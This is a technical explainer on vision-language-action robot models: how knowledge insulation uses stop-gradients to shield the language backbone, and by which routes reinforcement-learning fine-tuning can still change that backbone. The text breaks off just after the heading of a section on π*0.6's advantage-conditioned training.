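# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of vision-language-action models and gradient paths into the language backbone

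## What protects the language backbone during imitation training?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from web images and text to caption pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of robots. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term VLA to RT-2, a model that represented robot actions as text tokens and was trained on robot recordings and web data together.

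Vision-language-action models start from a pretrained model so that robots can use knowledge missing from their own training data. For example, a robot whose training data contains no eggplant might still pick one up on request, because the pretrained part of the model already links the word to the picture. Training on robot data can weaken that link. Several recipes protect it while the robot learns by imitating people, although the protection blocks less than its name suggests. Reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves from its own successes and failures, increasingly follows imitation training. It is unclear whether the protection still works at that stage, and the answer depends on exactly what it blocks.

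### The parts of the model

The backbone is the pretrained part of a VLA. Its image encoder turns camera pictures into vectors, and its language model processes those vectors together with the words of the instruction. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, builds its π series (π0, π0.5 and later the π0.6 family) on such a backbone. The company's paper *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how to shield the backbone. It uses PaliGemma, an existing VLM whose language model has about two billion parameters.

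The simplest way to get actions out of a language model is to write them as tokens, the units in which it handles text. A robot command is a list of real numbers, such as joint angles, and most VLAs predict a chunk of consecutive commands at once. Early models divided each number's range into bins and gave every bin its own token, so a chunk of 50 commands for a two-armed robot with 14 joint and gripper values takes 700 tokens. The newer FAST scheme first compresses the chunk by describing each joint's path as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounding the coefficients, and merging frequent patterns into single tokens. The backbone can learn action tokens just as it learned text, by predicting the next one. But generating them is slow. Driess and colleagues put the time for one second of movement at about 750 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card.

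To generate actions faster, some models use an action expert, a smaller set of weights (300 million parameters in the π models) that generates a whole chunk of actions in parallel. With one, π0 controls a robot at 10 Hz, compared with 1.3 Hz for models that generate action tokens one by one.

The expert produces continuous numbers by flow matching. During training, the procedure takes a recorded action chunk $a$, draws random noise $\omega$ of the same shape, and blends the two in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The expert, written $f$, receives the blend and must predict the direction that leads from the noise to the real actions:

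$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \big\| f(a^{\tau}) - (a-\omega) \big\|^2 .$$

(Driess and colleagues write the target with the opposite sign, but the two forms are equivalent.) At run time, the expert starts from pure noise and follows the directions it predicts in a few small steps to produce an action chunk. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model for laboratory robots, uses ten steps.

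*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, points out that the action expert receives the scene and the instruction only through the backbone's activations, so it relies on the backbone to link words to objects. If the backbone no longer separates "spoon" from "piece of trash", the action expert cannot recover the difference.

### Imitation, reward and the terms of reinforcement learning

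Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on demonstrations of the target task. A person steers the robot through the task many times, and training adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to what the person did. This means raising the probability of the recorded tokens if the model uses action tokens, or lowering the flow loss if it uses an action expert. Plain SFT treats the recorded action at every moment as correct, so it imitates clumsy demonstrations as well as skilled ones. It also doesn't use the robot's own attempts.

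Reward fills that gap with a numerical score for what the robot achieved, often as crude as 1 if the shirt ends up folded and 0 if it does not. Reinforcement learning methods change a policy (the mapping from observations to actions) so that it collects more reward. This is difficult because a single score at the end of several minutes gives little information about which of the thousands of earlier commands were good.

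The advantage is an attempt to divide up that credit by estimating how much better an action turned out than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. If a robot succeeds in folding the shirt in 60% of attempts from a given position, and in 80% after a certain grasp, that grasp has an advantage of 0.2. An action with a negative advantage can still precede a success.

Nobody knows the 60% and the 80% in advance, so a second network, called the critic or value function, has to estimate them. Trained on the outcomes of past attempts, the critic takes the current observation and predicts the reward still to come. The reward received plus the critic's prediction after an action, minus its prediction before the action, gives a usable estimate of the advantage.

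A policy gradient turns the estimates into weight changes. For each action that the policy has sampled, the method computes how the weights $\theta$ would have to move to make that action more probable, and then scales the movement by the estimated advantage $\hat{A}$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $s$ the situation and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the probability of action $a$. Good actions become more likely, bad ones less. PPO, the common variant, also limits how far one round of updates can shift the probabilities. If $\hat{A}$ is set to 1 and the sampled actions give way to a demonstrator's, the formula becomes the update of SFT on action tokens. Both kinds of training send gradients backwards through the same network, and in both the developer decides which weights the gradients may reach.

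Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are one way to restrict that reach. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction, so the layer uses $W_0 + BC$, where $B$ and $C$ are thin matrices. For a square matrix of width 2,048, the width of PaliGemma's language model, a rank-16 correction has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is in place, however, it changes what the backbone computes, so freezing the pretrained weights does not guarantee that the representations stay the same.

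### How knowledge insulation works

An action expert added to a pretrained VLM starts from random weights, so its first predictions are useless and its loss is large. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The pass runs through the expert into the backbone, whose activations the expert used. Driess and colleagues suspect that these early gradients damage the pretrained weights. Their remedy, knowledge insulation, combines three measures.

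They begin with the loss. The model trains on two objectives at the same time:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} .$$

The token loss is ordinary next-token prediction over text and FAST action tokens, while the flow loss is computed on the expert's output. Both losses use the same recorded movement, encoded as tokens for the first and as continuous numbers for the second. Masks switch each loss on or off for each example, so a captioned web picture contributes only to the token loss. At run time the robot uses only the expert to generate actions. The FAST tokens are used only in training, to give the backbone something to learn from.

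The next protection is the attention mask. In a transformer layer, each token computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the second token's value flows into the first. A mask blocks some of these pairs. Here the images, the instruction and the robot's state form a prefix. FAST tokens may attend to the prefix and to earlier FAST tokens. The expert's tokens may attend to the prefix and to one another, but not to the FAST tokens, which would reveal the correct actions during training and be missing at run time. No backbone token attends to the expert's tokens, so information passes only from the backbone to the expert. HybridVLA, an earlier design that also trains on both discrete and continuous actions, lets its discrete tokens attend to the continuous ones, and Driess and colleagues found that it did significantly worse on a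 drawer task.

A one-way street for information is still a two-way street for gradients, since the backward pass retraces the forward one in reverse. The last measure closes the return lane. A stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$, passes its input on unchanged in the forward pass and treats it as a constant in the backward pass. With $b$ for backbone and $a$ for action expert, and leaving out the mask and the scaling, the attention in each layer is:

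$$P_{bb} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Q_b K_b^{\top}\big), \qquad E_b = P_{bb} V_b$$

$$[\,P_{ab},\,P_{aa}\,] = \mathrm{softmax}\big([\,Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^{\top},\; Q_a K_a^{\top}\,]\big), \qquad E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa} V_a .$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values; $P$ holds the attention weights, and $E$ is the layer's output for each group of tokens. The first line is a normal language model. In the second, the expert combines the backbone's values with its own. The stop-gradient has to appear twice because the backbone influences the expert through both its values, which carry the content, and its keys, which help determine how much weight that content gets. If only the values were blocked, gradients could still reach the backbone through the attention weights. With both blocked, the derivative of the flow loss with respect to every backbone weight, including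 those in the image encoder, is exactly zero.

The gradient of the token loss is not blocked from the backbone. FAST tokens attend to the same prefix keys and values as the expert, so this gradient trains those keys and values to carry the information needed to predict movement. The expert benefits from this training even though its own gradient does not reach the backbone. Driess and colleagues say that blocking the expert's gradient is sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. Without the tokens, a backbone that has never been trained on robot data would receive no training signal about movement.

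Insulation thus protects the backbone from only one loss. The backbone's weights still change at every training step, under a loss computed largely on robot actions, so the insulated backbone is not the same as the original VLM. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that training all of a model's weights on a narrow set of robot data can erode its pretrained abilities, whichever paths the gradients take.

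As a side benefit, the factor $\alpha$ no longer has to balance the two losses, since they now act on separate sets of weights, and Driess and colleagues set it to 1. Other groups have placed the stop-gradient at different points. In LabVLA, the expert receives a single set of hidden states from the backbone through a small projection, whereas the π models exchange keys and values in every layer. Ren and colleagues put the stop-gradient just before that projection, so the flow loss trains only the projection and the expert. They also train the backbone on FAST tokens before attaching the expert.

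### What Driess and colleagues measured

The experiments use real robots on household tasks, with ten episodes per task and policy. In "table bussing", a one-armed robot sorts twelve objects into a bin for dishes and a bin for trash, scoring one point for each object placed correctly. The comparison of training speed used a large mixture of data from twelve robot configurations. π0, which trains on the flow loss alone and lets the gradient into the backbone, needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. The insulated model learned about as fast as π0-FAST, which has no expert and trains on action tokens only. Because π0 lacks both the action tokens and the stop-gradient, its slower learning is at least as much evidence for the tokens as for the stop-gradient. Computing two kinds of output adds about 20% to the computation needed for training,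 but the faster learning more than offsets this.

Freezing the backbone, the obvious way to preserve it, failed. Driess and colleagues report 0% performance with a frozen backbone, citing "items in drawer" and shirt folding. They attribute this to VLMs not being trained on robot data, which leaves their unmodified representations without what precise movement requires. Training therefore includes some change to the backbone, and the aim is to choose which loss causes it.

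The main evidence on language comes from the "items in drawer" task, in which a robot in a kitchen it has never seen must open a drawer, put three named objects inside and close it. Because the scene allows many sensible actions, the task can distinguish a policy that follows the instruction from one that acts on the image alone. Driess and colleagues measure language following as how often the robot attempts what the instruction asks for. The insulated model earned the most points and followed language best. π0 followed instructions poorly, as did the joint-training variant, which trained on both losses without the stop-gradient. π0-FAST followed language well but moved slowly and often failed to open the drawer. In a related demonstration, π0 grasped a piece of trash when told to put a spoon into the bin.

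Transfusion, another baseline, is a method borrowed from image generation. It produces continuous actions with the backbone's own weights and adds only small new layers for action input and output. It followed language better than π0 in table bussing, which suggests that continuous actions alone do not cause the harm. Driess and colleagues conclude that the cause is gradients from randomly initialised weights, of which Transfusion has few. The inference is reasonable, though Transfusion and π0 also differ in other ways.

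The advantage is smaller on other tasks. On DROID, a set of real-world tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45 (each ±0.09). On the simulated benchmark LIBERO, it set records on two suites of tasks but scored 85.8% on the suite with the longest tasks, well below OpenVLA-OFT's 94.5%. Driess and colleagues say that language following remains "far from perfect", which they attribute to correlations in the training data that let a model ignore the instructions.

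### Web data as a second protection

The recipe also includes web-data co-training, which is older than the stop-gradient. Developers mix image-and-text examples into the robot data so that the backbone keeps training on tasks it could already do. Driess and colleagues used captioning and question-answering datasets, and added indoor images in which the model must locate household objects.

The web data in this mixture complicates the drawer example. Driess and colleagues describe the joint-training run that followed language poorly as lacking both the stop-gradient and web data. With web data, joint training also followed language well, both in table bussing and with unfamiliar objects. Among the models trained on many robots, removing web data hurt language following most under joint training. These results suggest that the stop-gradient and web data partly substitute for each other, and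 that the backbone needs web data more when it is exposed to the expert's gradients. The substitution was incomplete, since joint training still completed less of the table-bussing task in the version trained on many robots.

Unlike a stop-gradient, co-training on web data can also help a robot handle objects absent from its robot data. Co-training mattered most in an experiment where a mobile robot had to move such objects from a kitchen counter into an open drawer. Kadam and Parsa report a similar pattern in the π0.5 ablations, where web data helped mainly with objects outside the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall task success. The average success rate on familiar tasks is therefore a poor test of whether web knowledge has survived, including after reinforcement learning.

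### Tests by other groups

If web data and action tokens each help protect the backbone, the stop-gradient's own effect is hard to isolate. Hancock and colleagues, at NVIDIA, Princeton and Stanford, note that the original study never tested the stop-gradient without FAST tokens. They ran that comparison, first in automated driving and then in robot manipulation. With and without action-token prediction, they compared a model that blocks the expert's gradient ("insulated") with one that lets it through ("coupled"). All versions keep the vision-language training.

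| Measure | Insulated, with action tokens | Coupled, with action tokens | Insulated, no action tokens | Coupled, no action tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, both parts trained together (route progress) | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Driving, backbone trained first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Driving, expert trained first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |
| Manipulation, rebuilt π0.5 (task progress) | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
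| Manipulation, MolmoAct2 (task progress) | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

The third column supports the condition set by Driess and colleagues, since insulation without action tokens performs worst in every row. With tokens, insulation roughly matches coupling in one row and trails it in the other four. Results are less unfavorable to insulation in a separate driving test, which compares predicted paths with recorded ones and doesn't simulate driving. In that test, insulation and coupling hardly differ with tokens, while without tokens coupling reduces the error by about a quarter.

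Those scores measure control, but the case for insulation rests on language ability. Hancock and colleagues' one measurement of language uses the short rationale their driving model writes before it acts, which an automatic judge compares with a reference. When the backbone and expert trained together with action tokens, 64.7% of the insulated model's rationales passed, compared with 64.9% of the coupled model's. The sign of the difference varied across the other schedules and test sets, and they find no consistent advantage for insulation. They add that this does not show whether the VLM's broader abilities survived. The test covers only driving rationales, which both models practised throughout training.

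These results are a reason to be less confident in insulation as a default, but they do not refute the original study. All the driving and manipulation took place in simulation. Each condition had only one training run, so it is unclear how much of any difference is due to chance. The rebuilt π0.5 was trained on about 350 hours of robot data. The published π0.5 checkpoint, trained with an insulated recipe on more than 10,000 hours, reached 40.0% on the same three manipulation tasks in another group's evaluation, higher than all four rebuilt versions.

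A test on real robots weakly suggests the opposite. For *FineART*, a dataset and model from Scale AI and Hugging Face, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) continued training the released π0.5 on two-armed manipulation with and without insulation, in each case with and without also teaching the model to name its next subtask in words. Insulation raised the success rate from 17.3% to 26.0% without subtask training and from 24.7% to 28.0% with it. Each rate comes from 150 trials, with a reported standard error of 3 to 4 points. The smaller gain is within the noise, and the larger is at most about two standard errors of the difference. Insulation also did not help on every task. In towel folding, the model with subtask training did better without it (44% against 32%). Practice in producing language during robot training may give some of the same benefit as the stop-gradient, which would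 fit what Driess and colleagues saw with web data, but these results are too weak to establish that.

Ren and colleagues report that, in their setup, letting the flow loss train the backbone made its representations "less reliable for downstream attention". They give no comparison to support this, and LabVLA's good results on a laboratory benchmark reflect its data and two training stages as well as the insulation of the backbone from the flow loss.

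### When the expert is no longer new

Nearly all the direct evidence for insulation is behavioural. Driess and colleagues scored what robots did and inferred what had happened inside the backbone. They did not compare its activations with those of the original VLM on fixed inputs, which would show whether its representations had drifted. A robot can ignore an instruction that its backbone still represents well, for instance because the expert has learned to disregard it. Most of the positive results also come from the company that developed the method and sells robot software built on it.

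The argument for blocking the gradient has another limitation that matters more for reinforcement learning. It concerns an expert with random weights, but the expert has already been through imitation training by the time reward is introduced. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the expert has had some prior training. They argue that robot data leads a new expert to ignore language. Each recording contains hundreds of different images and actions but only one instruction, so the easiest thing to learn is to predict actions from the images alone. Gradients from an expert that has learned this then corrupt the backbone. To prevent this, they first train the expert on only images and actions, with the VLM frozen, and add language afterwards.

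Xu and colleagues then compared blocking the gradient with training the backbone and expert jointly on a simulated pick-and-place benchmark. With a new expert, neither method did well on unfamiliar objects, with success rates of 58% when the gradient was blocked and 56% with joint training. With a prepared expert, these rates rose to 74% and 84%. The corresponding rates were 90% and 92% for unfamiliar containers, and 62% and 58% for unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings. So once the expert had been prepared, letting gradients reach the backbone did no general harm to the handling of new instructions, and in some tests it helped. Xu and colleagues conclude that insulation is not necessary for generalising to new language.

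When Xu and colleagues blocked the expert's gradient, they trained on robot data alone, unlike Driess and colleagues. The backbone appears to have had no other loss to learn from, which would make it effectively frozen. These runs still achieved 74% to 90% success on new objects and containers, whereas Driess and colleagues found 0% success with a frozen backbone. The two studies differ in their tasks, VLM and expert design, and Xu and colleagues give their expert its own pathway for processing visual features. Whether a frozen backbone suffices seems to depend on the design of the rest of the model.

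In a comparable case from the driving study, Hancock and colleagues used one schedule that trained the expert for 100,000 steps against a frozen backbone before training the two together. Coupling still gave better route progress than insulation, with or without action tokens. The language results give some reason for caution, because on unfamiliar driving scenes, with action tokens, 45.8% of the insulated model's rationales passed, against 38.8% of the coupled model's. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and there were only 273 scenes. When Choghari and colleagues trained π0.5 further, they also started with an expert that was already trained, and insulation did slightly better than coupling.

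The original reason for the stop-gradient is probably weaker by the time reinforcement learning begins, because the expert no longer produces the random gradients of early training. However, all of these studies trained by imitation, and the shortcut that Xu and colleagues describe can arise even with a trained expert if the instruction hardly varies in the data. A robot that practises one task for days under one instruction produces such data.

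## By which routes can a reward signal change the backbone?

Reward can change the backbone only if some loss turns it into gradients that reach trainable backbone weights. A method's design therefore determines whether reward can change the backbone, but how much the backbone changes has to be measured.

### What "reopening" can mean

The question of whether reinforcement learning "reopens" an insulated backbone runs together three different changes.

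The developer may remove the stop-gradient so that the action expert's loss also reaches the backbone. This path can be open even if nobody chose it for reinforcement learning. The public version of π0.5 in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, does not support insulation, so Choghari and colleagues had to add it themselves. Training all the weights with the unmodified code lets the flow loss reach the backbone during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward is used. Some recipes also change the gradient path between stages of imitation learning. Hancock and colleagues note that MolmoAct2 routes gradients differently in its broad robot training than in its later fine-tuning for a particular robot.

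Fine-tuning can also only remove a gradient block that the starting model had, and sources differ on whether π0.5 had one. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), a review, describes π0.5 as training its expert and backbone jointly with an end-to-end gradient, and says that only π0.5-KI and π0.6 block that gradient. Driess and colleagues describe the original π0.5 in the same way, while Hancock and colleagues list π0.5 among the models that block the gradient. These accounts probably refer to different versions, since the published checkpoint was trained with the block. A paper that says only that it "starts from π0.5" therefore doesn't establish whether its starting model was trained with the block.

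Reward can also change the backbone through the action-token loss, which insulation does not block. The backbone of an insulated model trains on action tokens throughout imitation. If training later uses reward to select or weight the tokens, the backbone will still change in response to reward, even with the stop-gradient in place.

Finally, the developer may keep the stop-gradient and drop the web data. This gives reward no new path to the backbone, but it removes the loss that kept training the backbone on vision-language tasks. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Physical Intelligence model that learns from reward, lists web data as part of pre-training but only robot episodes for the later, task-specific training.

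So a method can leave the stop-gradient in place and still let reward change the backbone. Reward can reach the backbone by four routes, and one small example can illustrate them all.

### The expert route

In the expert route, a policy gradient passes through the action expert into the backbone's keys and values. A policy gradient needs the probability of the action that the robot took, and flow matching, whose steps are deterministic, does not readily supply one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *πRL*, solve this by adding fresh random noise while the chunk takes shape. In the simpler of their two variants, a step moves the unfinished chunk $A$ a distance $\delta$ along the predicted direction $v$ and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The result $A'$ is a random draw around the mean $\mu = A + \delta v$, and its probability is easy to compute. For the backbone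 weights $\theta_b$, the chain rule then gives, up to transposes and leaving out the network that sets the noise:

$$\nabla_{\theta_b} \log p(A' \mid A) = \frac{A' - \mu}{\sigma^2}\;\delta\;\frac{\partial v}{\partial (K_b, V_b)}\;\frac{\partial (K_b, V_b)}{\partial \theta_b}.$$

From left to right, the factors measure how far the draw is from the mean, the length of the step, how sensitive the expert is to the backbone's keys and values, and how those keys and values depend on the backbone's weights. A stop-gradient sets the last factor to zero. Freezing the backbone has the same effect on its weights, because the developer doesn't update $\theta_b$.

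The toy example shrinks all this to two weights. Let the backbone have a single weight $b$ and a single input $x$, and let it produce the feature $h = bx$. The expert reads $h$ and draws an action from a Gaussian with mean $0.5h$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $x = b = 1$, the mean action is 0.5. Suppose the policy draws an action one standard deviation above the mean, and this action has an advantage of 1. The policy gradient on $b$ is

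$$\hat{A}\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial b} = 1 \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sigma^2} \cdot 0.5x = \frac{0.5}{\sigma}.$$

The gradient reaching the backbone is 2.5 at a noise of 0.2 and 1.0 at a noise of 0.5. A stop-gradient on $h$ makes it 0 in both cases. The expert's weight of 0.5 still receives a gradient of $h/\sigma$, which is 5 at the lower noise and 2 at the higher, so the expert keeps learning while the backbone stays unchanged.

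Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence on noise when they trained π0 at noise levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These levels scale the standard deviation but do not equal it. Training at 0.2 was unstable, and many more updates hit PPO's limit than at the higher levels. They attribute this to larger gradients at low noise. Their backbone was frozen, so these were the expert's gradients.

A developer can open this route without changing the loss. *Z-1* (Zioneer Robot Team, 2026) describes a method that trains π0.5 on simulated household tasks and uses Chen and colleagues' way of computing probabilities. By default, it freezes the backbone and updates only the expert. For tasks where that brings too little progress, it trains the backbone too, with the same objective, advantages and attempts. The team reasons that some failures come from misjudging where an object is or which object the instruction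 names, and that an expert reading a fixed backbone may be unable to correct them. The method adds no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Other algorithms need no probabilities. They train a critic to score actions, then change the policy to raise the score. The gradient runs from the score back through the action to the expert, and would continue into the backbone unless blocked. *TEMPO* (2026), a method of this kind, puts a stop-gradient in front of the expert during reinforcement learning and also freezes the backbone. Either measure alone would protect the backbone from this loss. The stop-gradient also shields a small trainable layer between the backbone and the expert.

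### The token route

The token route uses the reward to adjust the likelihood of discrete action tokens. In models such as OpenVLA, which output actions only as tokens, this is the ordinary policy gradient, and there is no action expert to insulate the backbone from. Insulated models also train on action tokens, so the route is relevant to them as well.

In the toy example, let the backbone choose between two tokens, one with logit $h$ (the score that the softmax turns into a probability) and the other with logit 0. The first token has probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. If it belongs to an action with advantage 1, the gradient on $b$ is

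$$\hat{A}\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial b} = 1 \cdot (1 - 0.731) \cdot x = 0.269.$$

With an advantage of −1 it would be −0.269. The calculation does not involve the expert, so a stop-gradient on the expert's input does not change the result.

Amin and colleagues built a loss of this form as a baseline. Their version of PPO has one term for the model's tokens and another for the action expert's continuous output. Each term multiplies the ratio of new to old probability by the advantage and has its own penalty for moving that ratio away from 1. The token term trains the backbone directly, while a stop-gradient can keep the expert term's gradient from reaching the backbone.

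Driess and colleagues say that an insulated backbone must also learn to predict actions itself. The token loss that teaches it to do so makes the stop-gradient workable in imitation learning, but it can also let reward change the backbone despite the stop-gradient. A developer can close this token route by freezing the backbone or by leaving the token loss out of the reinforcement-learning stage. If the stop-gradient stays and no other loss reaches the backbone, leaving out the token loss has the same effect as freezing the backbone. This need not cause the failure that Driess and colleagues saw with a frozen backbone, because by the reinforcement-learning stage the backbone has already learned from demonstrations.

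### The critic route

If the critic is a separate network, its prediction errors change only its own weights. Amin and colleagues use a separate critic built on a smaller VLM with 670 million parameters, and *RL Token* (2026) describes training a small actor and a small critic online beside the VLA. To save memory, other developers feed the critic features the policy already computes. Gradients from the critic's loss can then flow back into the network that produced those features.

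Suppose the toy critic predicts a return of $0.5h$, which is 0.5, and the robot in fact earns 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative with respect to $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\,\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5h - 1)^2 = (0.5 - 1)\cdot 0.5x = -0.25.$$

Training moves against the derivative, so this loss pushes $b$ up with a strength of 0.25, whatever the advantage is. The critic learns from every observation, including those in which the robot's action was exactly average and the policy gradient is zero.

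Whether the stop-gradient blocks this route depends on where the critic is attached. Chen and colleagues attach it to the output of the VLM for π0.5 and to the output of the action expert for π0. A critic on the expert's output can reach the backbone only through the expert's attention, so a stop-gradient there would block its loss along with any other that takes that path. A critic on the VLM's output bypasses the stop-gradient. Chen and colleagues freeze the VLM in their main experiments, so neither placement changes it there. Freezing the VLM and placing the critic are independent settings in the software they used. Its documentation, RLinf's *RL on π0 and π0.5 Models*, lists one setting that restricts training to the expert and another that moves the critic to the VLM. A user who allows the VLM to train and attaches the critic to it opens the critic route, and also the expert route unless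 the code contains a stop-gradient.

A developer who wants a trainable backbone can still keep the critic's gradients out of it with a separate critic or with a second stop-gradient just before the critic. *Z-1* avoids the problem by using GRPO, an algorithm that needs no critic. In GRPO, the policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its return minus the group's mean return, divided by the standard deviation of the group's returns.

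In the experiments in *RL Token*, every task has one fixed instruction, so the method leaves out the language embeddings in one step. A critic trained under these conditions can predict success from the images alone. If it shared the backbone, its loss would not penalize the backbone for losing the distinction between instructions. This risk is inferred from the setup, and *RL Token* avoids it by using small separate networks.

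### The data route

Reward can also act before training starts, by determining what the dataset contains. The loss is then ordinary imitation. In the simplest version, the robot attempts a task many times, someone discards the failures, and the model trains on the successes as if a person had demonstrated them. Advantage-weighted regression, a softer version, multiplies each example's loss by a weight that grows exponentially with the example's advantage. Amin and colleagues object that such weighting discards or nearly ignores much of the data. Their method, RECAP, instead uses advantage conditioning, which keeps both good and bad actions and gives the model an input indicating whether each action is good or bad.

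In the toy example, a token from a successful attempt gives $b$ a gradient of 0.269, the same as in the token route with an advantage of 1. A token from a discarded attempt gives 0. For advantage conditioning, suppose the label enters the logit as $h + cI$, where $I$ is +1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one, and the weight $c$ starts at 0. A bad action now gives $b$ a gradient of +0.269, because training raises the probability of whatever token the robot produced, given its label. A policy gradient would have pushed $b$ the other way. Only $c$ receives gradients of opposite sign for good and bad actions. In a real model, the label's effect is less separate, because the label is text and the backbone processes it with the same weights as everything else.

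On this route, a stop-gradient blocks the flow loss from reaching the backbone but not the token loss. If the model also learns to name its next subtask from the same episodes, that text loss reaches the backbone too. To prevent the token and text losses from changing the backbone, the developer has to freeze it or leave those losses out for these data.

The data route is easy to overlook because the training code can be identical to that of supervised fine-tuning, with no advantage term in the loss. Its effect on the backbone can also be delayed. A method may improve a policy with the backbone frozen and collect thousands of successful episodes, and later fine-tuning on those episodes may update every weight.

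### What web data changes

Web data closes none of these routes. It adds a loss that counteracts the change once the change has begun. Suppose that $b = 1$ is the best value for some captioning task, and that this task adds the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-1)^2$. At $b = 1$ its gradient is zero, so it does nothing to soften the first update from reward. If training keeps reinforcing the toy token with an advantage of 1, $b$ rises without limit, though ever more slowly. With the captioning loss in the mixture, $b$ settles near 1.23, where the two gradients cancel at about 0.227 each. Dropping the web data when reinforcement learning begins thus leaves the same routes open but lets the backbone travel further along them. (A real advantage would shrink as the policy improved, which also slows the movement.)

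Other loss terms can constrain a policy's actions without preserving its language ability. RLinf's *RL-based Sim-Real Co-Training* describes a recipe that adds an imitation loss to PPO, with a weight of 0.2 in the example configuration. The imitation loss uses recordings from a real robot, while the reward comes from simulation. This loss keeps the policy close to the demonstrated movements but does not train it to caption images or answer questions.

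Limits on the policy protect the backbone less than they appear to. PPO restricts how far action probabilities may shift, and some methods add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much the new action distribution differs from the old one. Neither directly constrains the features inside the network. If $b$ rises from 1 to 1.25 while the expert's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the mean action is still 0.5 and the KL divergence is zero. But the feature $h$ has changed by a quarter, so anything else that uses $h$, such as the part of the model that produces words, receives a different input.

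### Why a gradient is not a measure of drift

The toy example shows which losses reach $b$, but its numbers can't be used to rank the routes by the harm they do. The values of 2.5 for the expert route and 0.25 for the critic route don't imply that the expert route is ten times as dangerous.

One reason is that training averages over many actions, while the value 2.5 comes from a single draw. If the advantage is proportional to how far the action lies above the mean, say $k(a - \mu)$, the average gradient on $b$ is $0.5k$ at any noise level. Low noise then makes single gradients large and erratic without making the average larger. The average does depend on the noise if the method divides returns by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. The advantage is then $(a-\mu)/\sigma$ and the average gradient is $0.5/\sigma$, which again gives 2.5 and 1.0. How a method scales its advantages can therefore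 determine whether the noise setting affects the average gradient on the backbone.

Optimisers also rescale gradients. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step, gradients of 2.5 and 0.25 would therefore move $b$ by the same amount, set by the learning rate. Relative size still matters when several losses contribute gradients to the same weight, because the larger gradients dominate the sum. Learning rates can differ too. In their LIBERO experiments, Chen and colleagues set the critic's learning rate 20 times as high as the policy's.

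The direction of a change to the backbone matters at least as much as its size. The toy backbone's single weight, $b$, can only go up or down, but a real backbone has billions of weights. Suppose a second weight in the toy backbone affected only how the model names objects. A large gradient on $b$ would leave the naming unchanged, while a much smaller one on the second weight could spoil it. Successive updates can also cancel, so that many large steps end close to where they began, or small steps can add up to a large change. A change may also be an improvement, and Z-1 lets reward into the backbone in the expectation that the robot will then locate objects better.

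### Checking a method against the routes

All four routes require trainable backbone weights, which can be low-rank adapters, so the first thing to check in a paper is whether any are trainable during the reinforcement-learning stage. Chen and colleagues train no part of the backbone in their main experiments, so all four routes are closed. When the method in *Z-1* trains the backbone, the expert route is open, the critic route does not exist, and the stated policy loss has no term for action tokens. In Amin and colleagues' PPO baseline, the token route is open whether or not a stop-gradient blocks the expert's loss from updating the backbone. If a paper reports a stop-gradient but does not say whether the token loss continues during reinforcement learning, the word "insulated" does not show whether the token and data routes are open.

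| Route | Trainable backbone | Stop-gradient on the expert's input | Critic that shares the backbone | Loss on discrete action tokens | Web data in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert route: policy gradient through the action expert | Required | Closes the route | Not required | Not required | Can limit drift; route stays open |
| Token route: likelihood of action tokens, weighted by advantage | Required | No effect | Not required | Required | Can limit drift; route stays open |
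| Critic route: error in predicting the return | Required | Closes the route only if the critic reads the expert's output | Required | Not required | Can limit drift; route stays open |
| Data route: imitation loss on data that reward selected or labelled | Required | Blocks the flow loss but not token or text losses | Not required | Required if the stop-gradient stays, unless the same episodes carry a text loss | Can limit drift; route stays open |

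## Does advantage-conditioned training of π*0.6 bypass the insulation?

Physical Intelligence trains π*0.6 with RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"). RECAP keeps the stop-gradient, so the action expert's loss never reaches the backbone. But the robot's own attempts, labelled good or bad according to reward, also train the backbone through the discrete action tokens. Reward therefore influences the backbone through the training data, which knowledge insulation was not designed to prevent.

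### From a success label to a word in the prompt

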